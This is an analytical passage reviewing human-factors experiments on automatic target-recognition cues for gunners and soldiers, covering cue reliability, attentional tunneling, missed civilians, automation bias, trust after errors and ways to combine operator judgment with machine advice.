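Chen and Terrence also quote a rule about how reliable an aid has to be. In 2005, Wickens and Dixon, at the University of Illinois, combined the results of earlier experiments and put the "cross-over point" at a reliability of 0.70. Below it, people did worse with the aid than with none. They must have been unable to ignore a bad aid completely, or they would have done no worse than they would have alone. For example, when the aid draws a box around a bush, the operator still notices the box and spends time checking it.

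Both sets of cues in the gunnery experiment were below 70 percent, but the experiment could not test the rule because it had no group without cues. The synthesis drew its figure from many kinds of diagnostic aids, which are systems that tell a person whether something is wrong or present, so the figure may not apply to a gunsight.

Reliability is also hard to define for a gunsight. To calculate the percentage of the time the software is right, a tester has to count the times it correctly gives no alert. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, explains that this does not work well for a pilot's moving view of the ground, because no one can say how many chances for a false alarm it contains. Evaluators of recognition software therefore plot the share of targets found against the number of false alarms. If Chen and Terrence had counted another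 80 empty moments in which the false-alarm-prone system correctly gave no alert, its reliability would have risen from 60 to 92 percent without any change in what the gunner felt or saw.

An aid's usefulness also depends on how many answers it chooses from. See and colleagues describe an experiment by Weisgerber and Savage (1990) in which an aid named ships from seven classes. People were more accurate with the aid even when it was right only half the time. A guess would be right one time in seven, so the aid's suggestions still gave them a good deal of information. A yes-or-no aid that is right half the time on equal numbers of targets and non-targets gives the operator no information.

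See and colleagues also mention 70 percent as a useful minimum, but they mean the share of targets detected, with no more than four false alarms per image. A designer who confused their figure with the one from Wickens and Dixon could approve software that found 70 percent of targets but gave the operator far too many false cues.

### A later test with augmented reality

In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) looked directly for the cross-over point. They showed 140 students and online workers still pictures of grassland and asked them to click on every tank. In most of the pictures, a program had placed tank icons above some objects, as a soldier's augmented-reality display might. The program's only errors were leaving tanks unmarked for one group and marking houses as tanks for the other. Each person worked at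 six levels of reliability, from 25 to 100 percent, and also searched one set of pictures without icons.

Putting icons on houses made people miss more tanks than they did without help, even when the program made only a few errors. Leaving tanks unmarked never had this effect, even when three-quarters of them had no icon. Across the experiment, people in the false-alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose program left tanks unmarked, although every tank they were looking for had an icon above it. They also clicked on more houses.

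Search time probably explains much of this. When the program missed more tanks, people made up for its errors by searching longer, and they reported more mental fatigue. When it marked more houses, they spent less time on each picture. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter of icons overwhelmed people and they partly gave up. Soldiers in danger would presumably try harder, but the researchers doubt they could keep it up over a long watch.

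The design may exaggerate the difference at low reliability. The group with missing icons had 36 tanks at every reliability level. In the false-alarm group, marked houses replaced some of the tanks, so at 25 percent reliability there were only nine tanks and 27 marked houses. People may stop searching sooner when tanks are that scarce, regardless of the icons. But at 85 percent, the false-alarm group had 30 tanks and only six marked houses, so scarcity is unlikely to explain the harm that appeared after a few errors.

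Monfort and colleagues concluded that no single level of reliability separates useful aids from harmful ones. The threshold depends on the type of error, the distance to the target and whether accuracy, time or effort is being measured. False icons did more damage on distant objects, which people could not easily check. The researchers therefore suggest that designers might mark only nearby targets and leave the operator to search farther out, unless the software is very reliable at long range. This would remove much of the reason for having an aid, since distant targets are the hardest for people to see.

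The results seem to favor a high threshold, which produces misses instead of false alarms, but the participants had no time limit and no other task, so they could make up for the misses by searching longer. A gunner who is also driving a robot has to take that time away from driving, and some of Chen and Terrence's students did badly when they had to do both. A high threshold therefore suits an operator with time to search unaided. An overloaded operator may need more cues but have less time to reject the false ones.

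One remedy is to let soldiers set the threshold themselves, which some sensors then in development would have allowed. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting how far soldiers can lower it. A missed tank can kill the crew, while a false alarm seems only to waste a few seconds, so soldiers have a strong reason to choose a setting that marks too much. The two groups trusted their icons about equally, even though one missed far more tanks, so soldiers might not notice the harm.

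## What operators miss when a cue directs their attention

Even a correct cue can make an operator miss something. It shortens the search by directing the operator's eyes straight to one object, which leaves less attention for everything unmarked. Psychologists call this attentional tunneling.

### How a cue shortens a search

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard formula to estimate the time a cue saves. Suppose someone looks for a target among n similar objects, checks them one at a time and stops on finding it. On average:

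search time = a + (n × T) / 2

T is the time to inspect and reject one object, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because the searcher checks, on average, half the other objects before reaching the target. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T.

In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, a cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues calculate that a was 4.6 seconds and T a third of a second. With 32 other objects, those values give about 9.9 seconds without a cue and 4.9 with one. Nearly all of the 4.9 seconds goes to confirming the target and responding. With a cue this good, an operator can save much more time only by confirming less carefully or responding faster.

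Suppose one of the 32 other objects is something important that the operator was not looking for. Without a cue, an operator who checks objects in random order has about a one in two chance of looking at it before finding the target. With a perfect cue, the operator will not look at it unless they keep searching after finding the target.

Studies of radiologists suggest that marks on an image pull attention away from the rest of it. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews several of them. In 1993, Krupinski and colleagues circled one region of each chest X-ray for radiology residents. The circles gave no useful information about whether there was a tumor, yet the residents became better at judging what was inside them and worse at finding tumors outside. In 2012, Drew and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched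 cloudy images for a letter, and confirmed that marks narrowed the area people searched.

### Soldiers who missed the more important object

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes an experiment in which 16 people, half of them military, searched for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines in a landscape projected around them across 270 degrees of their view. For half the targets, an arrow in their glasses pointed toward the target and became an aiming mark when the target came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, and the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority over finding ordinary targets.

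The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. People were more likely to find expected objects than unexpected ones, regardless of the objects' priority. Telling people that the device mattered most therefore did not make up for its rarity.

The position of the cue made some difference. People found the device more often when the arrow sat at the edge of the display and the aiming mark lay over the target than when both symbols stayed in the center of the display, wherever the target was.

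Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, tested 16 military personnel who piloted a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. Some targets had cues, which were either always right or right 75 percent of the time. The cues again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. Yeh's 2000 dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, which evidently covers the same research, adds that these unexpected targets appeared together with a cued object.

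Better software may therefore make operators worse at noticing what it does not mark. An operator whose cues have always been right has much less reason to keep looking around than one whose cues are wrong one time in four. Adding errors on purpose would be foolish, because it would also make the cues less useful. But a test that measured only cued targets would record each improvement in the software as a pure gain. The experiment had only 16 participants, so it is better evidence that tunneling happens than of how large the effect is.

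The researchers also varied how realistic the terrain looked. Yeh and Wickens found that people relied more on reliable cues when the images were more realistic. Yeh's dissertation suggests this was because the added detail made the targets harder to see; realism did not directly change people's trust in the display. If that is right, real terrain, haze and distance should also make people rely more on reliable cues.

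In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), half the participants steered through the terrain themselves. Steering did not directly change their trust, but it took mental effort, which affected how well they coped with unreliable cues. A gunner who is also controlling a robot may have the same difficulty.

Another experiment with soldiers, which Warden and colleagues review, compared a cue on a handheld display with an arrow in a headset, which saves the soldier from looking down at a screen. Both cues were right 85 percent of the time. The headset arrow helped more when it was right, but it did more harm when it pointed at something that was not a target. Soldiers using the headset were also less likely to notice high-priority threats that had no cue.

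### Civilians without a cue

Software that looks for enemy vehicles normally leaves civilians unmarked. Chen and Terrence tested the effect of this in 2007, a year before their experiment with unreliable cues. Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* evidently describes the same study. Twenty students did the same gunnery, robot and question-answering tasks as in 2008, either without cues, with the vibrating belt alone, or with the belt and marks on the screen. The cues were always right but pointed only to hostile targets, so the students had to find the neutral targets, which represented civilians, by themselves.

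The cues significantly improved the students' gunnery and helped them with the robot and the questions, but the students noticed significantly fewer civilians. Chen and Terrence think the cues let students switch between tasks more efficiently, so that they spent less time looking at the gunner's screen.

A good aid is supposed to allow this kind of reliance. But a still belt meant only that there was no new enemy. To find civilians, the students had to look at the screen when they had no cue.

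The 2008 experiment showed a difference in the same direction. Students given the false-alarm-prone cues, which covered every hostile target, found an average of 36 percent of the civilians, while those given the miss-prone cues found 49 percent. The experiment was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

A large part of the operator's job is to notice civilians, because an operator who hasn't seen them cannot weigh the harm to them. If cues help operators find tanks but make them notice fewer civilians, operators get better at what software can already do but worse at the part of the job that requires a human.

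The researchers counted only whether the students reported the neutral figures, which stood along the route and not necessarily near an enemy, so the experiment does not show that the students would have shot more civilians. A gunner who looks carefully through the sight before firing might still notice someone beside the target. But a magnified sight shows only a small part of the scene, and a person just outside that view could be within reach of the blast.

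An obvious remedy is to mark civilians as well as targets, so that the gunner has a reason to look at both. None of the experiments described here tested this. Marking civilians would require software that can recognize civilian vehicles and people, and it would add marks to a display that may already have too many. Monfort and colleagues found that false tank icons made people miss real tanks, although a civilian mark with a different shape might be less confusing.

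Marking civilians could also falsely reassure operators. If the software marked seven of ten civilians in a street, the operator would probably notice those seven but might assume no one else was there. A trial of such a display would therefore need to count how many of the unmarked civilians people noticed when the marks on the others were shown and when they were hidden.

### Cues that people follow without checking

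A cue can also narrow attention so much that the operator fails to examine even the marked object properly. Warden and colleagues tested this with 56 students who wore a headset and searched a room for one of 48 small objects built from toy blocks. Before each search, the headset showed a picture of the target for five seconds. The students then searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or the picture, which stayed in view.

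For half the students, the cues were always right. For the others, the cue was wrong in one search out of six. In these searches, the arrow or map led to an object in the room that resembled the target but differed in, for example, color and shape. The correct response was to report that the target was missing. The researchers had warned these students that the cues might not be reliable.

Compared with unaided search, the arrow improved speed by 1.45 standard deviations and the map by 0.87, both large effects, while the picture slowed it by 0.44. All three cues improved average accuracy, which was 65 percent without help.

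The table compares accuracy with the arrow and the picture, then applies those rates to 600 searches, 100 of them with a wrong cue.

| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Errors in 500 searches with a right cue | 55 | 100 |
| Errors in 100 searches with a wrong cue | 87 | 57 |
| Total errors | 142 | 157 |

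The arrow leads to slightly fewer errors overall than the picture. But most of its errors occur when the cue is wrong, and most of these probably involve accepting the similar object that the arrow marked. In a gunsight, that could mean firing at a truck because it looks like a missile launcher. The picture leads to fewer errors of this kind, so which display is safer depends on how much worse it is to hit the wrong object than to miss the right one.

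At these rates, the arrow would make searches more accurate only if it were right more than about 68 percent of the time. That is close to the 70 percent figure from Wickens and Dixon, but this may be a coincidence. People who saw more errors would probably check more carefully, which would change the rates. The 13 percent also comes from few searches, since each of the 28 students saw only two wrong arrows.

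People took longer to respond when a cue was wrong, so some of them may have sensed a problem. With the arrow, however, they had to compare the object with their memory of the picture. Warden and colleagues think the picture encouraged a more careful comparison because it stayed in view. This suggests using an arrow to guide people's search and a reference picture to help them confirm what they find. The experiment did not test that combination, which might keep much of the arrow's speed, although a careful comparison would use some of the time saved.

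Another possible remedy is to remove a cue once the operator has noticed it. A bright mark that stays on the display may keep drawing the gunner's eye back, and removing it would leave the gunner freer to examine the object and its surroundings. But a gunner who looked away might then lose the object, much as soldiers testing the ATLAS touchscreen lost their place in the search. These experiments did not test such a display either. The closest evidence is a 2004 radiology study by Zheng and colleagues, which Kneusel and Mozer also review. Radiologists missed more unmarked abnormalities when marks appeared with the image, but marks that appeared after a first reading had little effect.

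Recent evidence for tunneling is weaker than the evidence that people follow wrong cues. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments in which people looked for an ordinary target and a rarer, more important one that never had a cue. The experiments used a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual scene. Cues made search more efficient in all three, but people often followed wrong cues. They did so slightly more when one cue gave the general direction and a second marked the exact place. There was only a trend toward missing the important target.

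### Graded highlights in place of boxes

A box shows the software's answer as yes or no. An object that scores just above the threshold gets the same box as one that the software is almost certain about, and an object just below it gets nothing. In graded highlighting, the strength of the mark depends on the score, so a doubtful object still gets a faint mark. This is meant to keep operators from overlooking a real target because its score was slightly too low for a box.

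Kneusel and Mozer tested the idea with satellite photographs in which people looked for a McDonald's restaurant. A neural network scored every part of each photograph. One display put red boxes around the most likely places, about six per image, while another tinted the image red, more strongly where the score was higher. In one experiment, 90 people heard a buzzer after each wrong click and could try again. In another, a different group of 90 had to choose one answer before learning whether it was right.

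| | No marks | Boxes | Graded tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with retries | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, single answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Seconds spent on an image with no restaurant, with retries | 9.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |

The tint helped people find more restaurants than the boxes did, but it made them spend almost two seconds longer on images that had none. That delay could matter in reconnaissance, where most images may contain no targets. When people had to give a single answer, both the tint and the boxes made them more likely to choose a place in an image with no restaurant. Even so, people with either highlighting were better at telling restaurants from other places than unaided people or the network alone.

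The network scored some restaurants too low to give them a box. People also found more of these with the tint than with boxes or without marks. The boxes did not make people miss more of them than they missed without marks, although the radiology studies had led Kneusel and Mozer to expect that they would. This may be because the instructions warned people that a restaurant could be outside the boxes. Each image contained at most one restaurant, so the experiment could not show whether people would overlook a second, unexpected object.

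In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), Army researchers and their colleagues tested a softer mark with 40 male active-duty soldiers. Each guarded a virtual checkpoint while another soldier approached among civilians. The participants had to use his camouflage pattern to tell whether he was a friend or an enemy, then let him pass or shoot him. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in one of four windows. Each participant completed 24 trials without marks, 24 with a yellow box around the approaching soldier and 24 with a soft yellow glow. The marks also appeared by mistake on three or four civilians at a time, so only 20 to 25 percent of the marks were correct.

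Neither mark helped the soldiers notice the approaching man sooner or judge him more accurately. The soldiers mistook friends for enemies 31 percent of the time and enemies for friends 15 percent of the time. The marks could not be expected to correct this, because they looked the same on friends and enemies. With the box, soldiers made their decision when the man was an average of 25 meters away, slightly closer than with the glow (27.3 meters) or without marks (27.7 meters).

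Soldiers also showed no clear sign of tunneling. They reported the civilian in the window 87.5 percent of the time overall, and neither mark had a notable effect. But this was a weak test, because the civilian appeared in about 80 percent of trials, kept moving and was always in one of the same four places, so the soldiers expected to see someone there. The nuclear device in the 1998 experiment was unexpected. The two results are compatible if cues mainly make people miss things they don't expect.

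Soldiers rated their frustration at about 45 out of 100 with the glow, compared with 38 with the box and 36 without marks. Several said the glow hurt their eyes, perhaps because its grainy edge seemed to flicker as the man moved. Soldiers using the glow reported the civilian 81 percent of the time when the civilian appeared while they were already looking at the approaching man, compared with 90 percent when the appearance did not depend on where they were looking. The researchers treat this as a tentative sign that the glow might reduce awareness of the surroundings.

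These results do not contradict those from the satellite images, because the soldiers' soft glow did not vary with the software's confidence. They do show that a highlight that works on a still photograph may be unpleasant on a moving person.

The Army researchers suggest keeping the box and showing the software's confidence beside it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues (2017), who found that graded confidence information reduced tunneling in a computer-aided detection task. However, a separate indicator gives the operator one more thing to remember, and people without training often misread displays of probability. The indicator also would not help the gunner tell a tank from a similar-looking truck if the software gave both the same high score.

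Some systems for radiologists score a suspicious area only when the radiologist asks, so they don't direct the eye. Kneusel and Mozer cite evidence that this improves diagnosis compared with conventional marks. A gunner could use such a system to check an object already found, but it would do little to shorten the search, which is the main reason for putting cues in a gunsight.

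## When operators accept a wrong cue or reject a right one

An operator who accepts a wrong cue may still have made the best decision available. If nine in ten cues have been right, a blurred image is a poor reason to reject the next one, even though accepting it will sometimes be a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of any, instead of checking the evidence. To measure it, researchers need a standard for how much an operator should rely on the machine.

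### How much evidence to demand

This standard comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions on uncertain evidence that dates from the 1940s. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies the theory to a person who receives an alert and also examines the evidence.

For a gunner, the evidence is the image in the sight. Its strength is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the image would be if the object were a target with how probable it would be if it were not. For example, if a shape like a gun barrel appears in 80 percent of looks at real tanks and in 20 percent of looks at the software's false alarms, seeing that shape has a likelihood ratio of 4. The gunner should accept the cue when the ratio is higher than a criterion, β:

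best β = U × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the cue precision, and U is the harm of firing at a non-target divided by the harm of letting a real target go. The formula comes from comparing the expected harm of the two errors. After a cue, the odds that the object is a target are p to 1 − p. Multiplying those odds by the image's likelihood ratio gives the updated odds, and firing is the better choice when they exceed U.

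The table shows this calculation for the best and worst cues in the 1994 helicopter simulation, when there were six vehicles in the area. The values of U are only examples.

| U | Best β at 86% precision | Best β at 21% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (missing a target is five times worse) | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 1 (both errors are equally bad) | 0.17 | 3.7 |
| 10 (hitting a non-target is ten times worse) | 1.7 | 37 |

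If both errors are equally bad, a gunner whose cues are right 86 percent of the time should accept a cue unless the image is at least six times more typical of a non-target than of a target. A gunner whose cues are right 21 percent of the time should reject a cue unless the image is at least 3.7 times more typical of a target. If hitting a non-target is ten times worse than missing a target, even the 86 percent cue needs some support from the image. The barrel-like shape is enough to justify firing, because it raises the probability of a target to 96 percent. With the 21 percent cue, the same shape raises it to only 52 percent, so the gunner should not fire.

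The absence of a mark is also evidence, because it makes an object less likely to be a target. If the software marks 60 percent of targets and almost nothing else, an operator should demand about 2.5 times as much evidence before calling an unmarked object a target as they would without the software. If it marks 90 percent, they should demand about ten times as much. An operator who ignores an unmarked tank in plain view is demanding far more evidence than either figure justifies.

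By this standard, operators with better software should accept a larger share of the wrong cues they receive, though they will receive fewer of them. A count of accepted wrong cues therefore doesn't measure bias. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 expert analysts of radar images. When the recognition software was more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also gave more false alarms. This could be automation bias, or it could be consistent with the formula. The rates of detections and false alarms aren't enough to distinguish the two, because the answer also depends on how serious each kind of error is and how much the analysts could have learned from the images.

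Gunners can also go wrong by giving too much weight to their own look at the object. The 20 percent in the barrel example applies to objects the software has already marked, perhaps because they had a barrel-like shape. Among all the rocks and trucks in the area, the share might be only 2 percent. A gunner who relied on general experience would then put the likelihood ratio at 40 instead of 4. With the 21 percent cues and U at 10, that gunner would fire when the right decision is to hold. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that the person and the aid have independent information about each object, which isn't true when a gunner checks a thermal cue on the same thermal image.

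### What a person and an aid can achieve together

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the best result a person and an aid could reach together if the person gave each cue the right weight. They expressed it as a sensitivity score. The table converts their scores into the approximate share of correct decisions when half the objects are targets and both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Person alone | Aid alone | Best possible together |
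|---|---|---|
| 69% | 60% | 71% |
| 69% | 69% | 74% |
| 69% | 84% | 85% |

The gains are small even for a perfect operator, and they are largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. An operator who gives a poor aid too much weight can do worse than they would alone, and one who gives a very good aid too little weight will do worse than the aid.

If software became much better than gunners at telling tanks from trucks, a gunner's opinion on the vehicle type would add almost nothing and might do harm. The case for human confirmation would then depend on factors the software does not assess, such as whether the crew is surrendering.

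### How far people fall short

In laboratory tests, people usually shift their judgment toward an aid's advice, but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked 113 people across three experiments to decide whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The aid was right 93 percent of the time, and participants knew this. They were right about 84 percent of the time alone and about 90 percent with the aid, so they would have done better by copying it every time. By Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, someone who perfectly combined their own judgment with the aid's advice would have been right about 95 percent of the time.

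Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven mathematical models of how a person might combine the two judgments. People's overall accuracy came closest to a model in which they defer to the aid at random, at a rate equal to how often it is usually right. But none of the models fit people's answers after each kind of advice, so it is unclear how they were using the aid.

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. People did no better with the number, even when they earned points for correct answers. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tried other ways of presenting the aid's judgment, and these did not help either. A gunsight that shows a score next to each box may therefore help less than its designers expect.

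People seem to make the poorest use of an aid when it could help them most. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a test with 127 people in which performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found that people were very inefficient at combining their own judgment with the aid's.

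These tests may understate how well a cautious operator would do in the field. A laboratory aid stays equally reliable throughout the test, whereas recognition software can go from nearly perfect to mostly wrong when the terrain changes. An operator who trusts the software slightly too little loses some accuracy on familiar ground but is partly protected when the software starts to fail. However, an operator who ignores most of the cues gains little from having them.

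### Distrust after a visible error

People are also reluctant to use aids in tests that look more like target recognition. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) gave nearly 275 students a visual detection task and found that they tended to rely on themselves. The students favored automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but during the task they were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one. Dzindolet and her colleagues suggest this is because people expect automation to be perfect. If so, a single mistake would count against a machine more than against a person.

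In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the automated aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

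In a later experiment, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changed from one decision to the next. Seventy-five people picked out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and rated their trust in it after each of 40 decisions. One failure lowered trust more than one success raised it. A failure lowered trust slightly more when the person had chosen the right picture before seeing the advice, but this difference was only marginally significant.

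Recognition software often makes mistakes that look absurd to a person, such as marking a bush as a tank, and these could lead operators to reject correct cues. A gunner who sees several such mistakes may conclude that the software is also bad at finding distant vehicles, which the gunner can't easily check. The most obvious errors would then influence trust the most, even though they are the easiest to reject.

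People can also trust advice too much, and the form of the advice makes a difference. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people in a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, choosing which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some versions of the software only organized the relevant information, while others recommended choices. Reliable automation made decisions faster. When the more reliable automation was wrong, though, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organized the information. With less reliable automation, errors in both kinds of support reduced accuracy.

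Someone given only information still has to compare the options before deciding, and may notice an error while doing so. A recommendation lets them skip the comparison. By this reasoning, a list of detected vehicles leaves more room for the operator's judgment than a list that ranks them in the order to attack, which the ATLAS engineers planned to add later.

### Experience with AI and military training

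Knowing more about AI might help people decide when to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

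Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. After advice from the algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people see its limits as they learn more.

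The curve shows how often people switched, whether or not switching was a mistake. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time, but participants did not know this. In the practice rounds, participants identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing should follow any advice they have reason to think is better than a guess. The right-hand end of the curve is also based on only the 25 participants who answered both questions about AI correctly.

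In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores.

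Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to young members of the public. The cadets' response fits the formula, which gives more weight to a more reliable source. But both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, so the description didn't reflect a real difference in reliability. Operators who rely on reported test results can be misled if the reports are wrong.

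The study also reports that people rejected right AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that rejecting right advice was more common than following wrong advice. But if about half the advice was right, that figure means cadets did not switch their answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with right advice. They had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of those rounds they had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch. The 45 percent is therefore a poor measure of how often people reject right advice that contradicts them.

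The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better evidence, but its cause is hard to identify. West Point's teaching about AI and combat decisions could explain it, but so could the way the school selects its students. The cadets were also much better at the task than the public, who got only 52 percent right in practice, and people who can work out the answer themselves have less need of advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

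The test did not cover the other half of automation bias, which is overlooking something because the software did not flag it. Participants always gave an answer of their own and never had to notice an aircraft that the software had missed.

### From the laboratory to combat

The nine-country study tested the general public, and many participants in the other experiments were students. The cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course grade. None of the participants could hurt anyone or come under fire. Gunners probably also weigh cues imperfectly, since people do the same when judging colored dots and faces, but the rates measured in these experiments are much less likely to apply to gunners.

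One reason is that Bartlett and McCarley told participants after every trial whether they had been right. A gunner who rejects a cue, or who fires from a distance, may not find out what the object was. Without feedback, operators would find it harder to learn how precise the cues are, and even harder to notice when that precision changes.

Targets are also rarer in the field than in most experiments, so a larger share of the same software's cues are wrong. Meyer and Kuchar review research showing that people adjust their criterion too little when signals become rarer or the consequences of errors change. Researchers have found this in military target detection, factory inspection and the reading of dental images. A crew that learned to trust its cues where targets were common would probably keep accepting them too easily where targets are rare.

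Danger changes how much each mistake matters to the operator. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the whole system have the same interests, but in a firefight, a missed tank may kill the crew, while a wrong shot may kill people the crew never sees. In the table above, a gunner who considers a miss five times worse than a wrong shot should accept a 21 percent cue even when the image slightly favors a non-target. That gunner could fire at a truck without trusting the software. Training about automation bias would not prevent this error, because it comes from how the gunner weighs the two mistakes. Commanders would have to address it through the rules of engagement.

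Stress can also lead people to reject correct information. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead. A rule telling operators to trust themselves over the machine would not have prevented the shootdown.

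### Judging before seeing the advice

Operators who answer before they see the machine's answer have to look at the evidence, but it is less clear that they use the advice better. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2006 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on an aid about equally whether its advice came before or after the image. Participants in the aircraft and picture-memory experiments all answered first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first reduced errors.

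In the aircraft test, the first judgment took up to 10 seconds. In a search for targets, it could take much longer, because an operator who has to search without cues loses most of the time the cues would save.

A gunsight could avoid this by showing where the object is but hiding the label "tank" until the gunner has named it. Since the gunner has to examine the object anyway, this might add only the second or two needed to enter an answer. The location mark would still suggest that something was there, but not what it was. None of these experiments tested such a display. The result from Yang and colleagues suggests that gunners using one might lose trust in the software faster than its record justified if they often found that they had been right and the software wrong.

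### Showing operators the failures

The examples that operators see in training affect how readily they correct the software later. For *In Automation We Trust* (2020), Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues had people review 25 images that a simulated program had labeled. Some saw only images labeled with high confidence, while others saw low-confidence images or a mixture. Those who had seen only high-confidence examples later changed significantly fewer of the program's labels and trusted it more. A manufacturer that trains crews with its clearest images could therefore produce operators who accept too many of the software's labels, even if every label in the course is correct.

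Showing crews a set of 25 images that includes the software's failures takes minutes and can be done before an engagement. But the soldier-detection studies show that visible errors can also make people reject a reliable aid. The training images should therefore contain errors about as often as the crew will meet them, and come from the kind of terrain where the crew will operate. This is hard to arrange before anyone has tried the software on that terrain.

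Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a session of about 45 minutes, Bartlett and McCarley's participants had 50 practice trials with feedback on each, but still used the aid poorly. Military training could last much longer, and the cadets' results suggest that it might help.

### Explaining why the software errs

An explanation can keep operators from giving up on an aid after its first mistake. In the 2003 soldier-detection studies, students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The explanation seems to have made errors easier to excuse without helping the students recognize them.

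An explanation would probably be more useful if it helped operators recognize when to doubt a cue. A gunner who knows that the software can't tell a burned-out tank from a working one knows which cues need a closer look, whereas "the software looks for warm shapes of the right size" only gives a reason for errors in general. In the formula, this warning about burned-out tanks lowers the precision for one group of objects and leaves it unchanged for the rest. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that is consistent with this. It found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

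Unlike a briefing, the closer look takes time during an engagement. If it takes five seconds and applies to one cue in ten, it adds an average of half a second per cue.

### A second sensor or a second person

A second source of evidence can help more than any change in the operator's attitude if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a laser radar confirms 90 percent of the real targets that a thermal system marks but only 10 percent of its false alarms. If a thermal cue has a 21 percent chance of being real, confirmation by the laser would raise that chance to 71 percent. If the laser shared many of the thermal system's errors and confirmed 60 percent of its false alarms, the chance would rise to only 29 percent.

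Software can compare the two sensors before it shows a cue, so this check need not take any of the operator's time. But a system that showed only cues on which both sensors agreed would drop one in ten of the real targets that the thermal system had found.

A second person is slower and may be less independent. Two people looking at the same thermal image tend to make the same mistakes, and the second may defer to the first if they know the first person's answer. Someone with a different view, such as the operator of a drone above the target, could notice a civilian car that a wall hides from the gunner. That check takes at least another look and a message. A ten-second delay may be acceptable before an attack on a parked vehicle, but a fast drone might cross the range of the Marines' robotic machine gun in twenty seconds.

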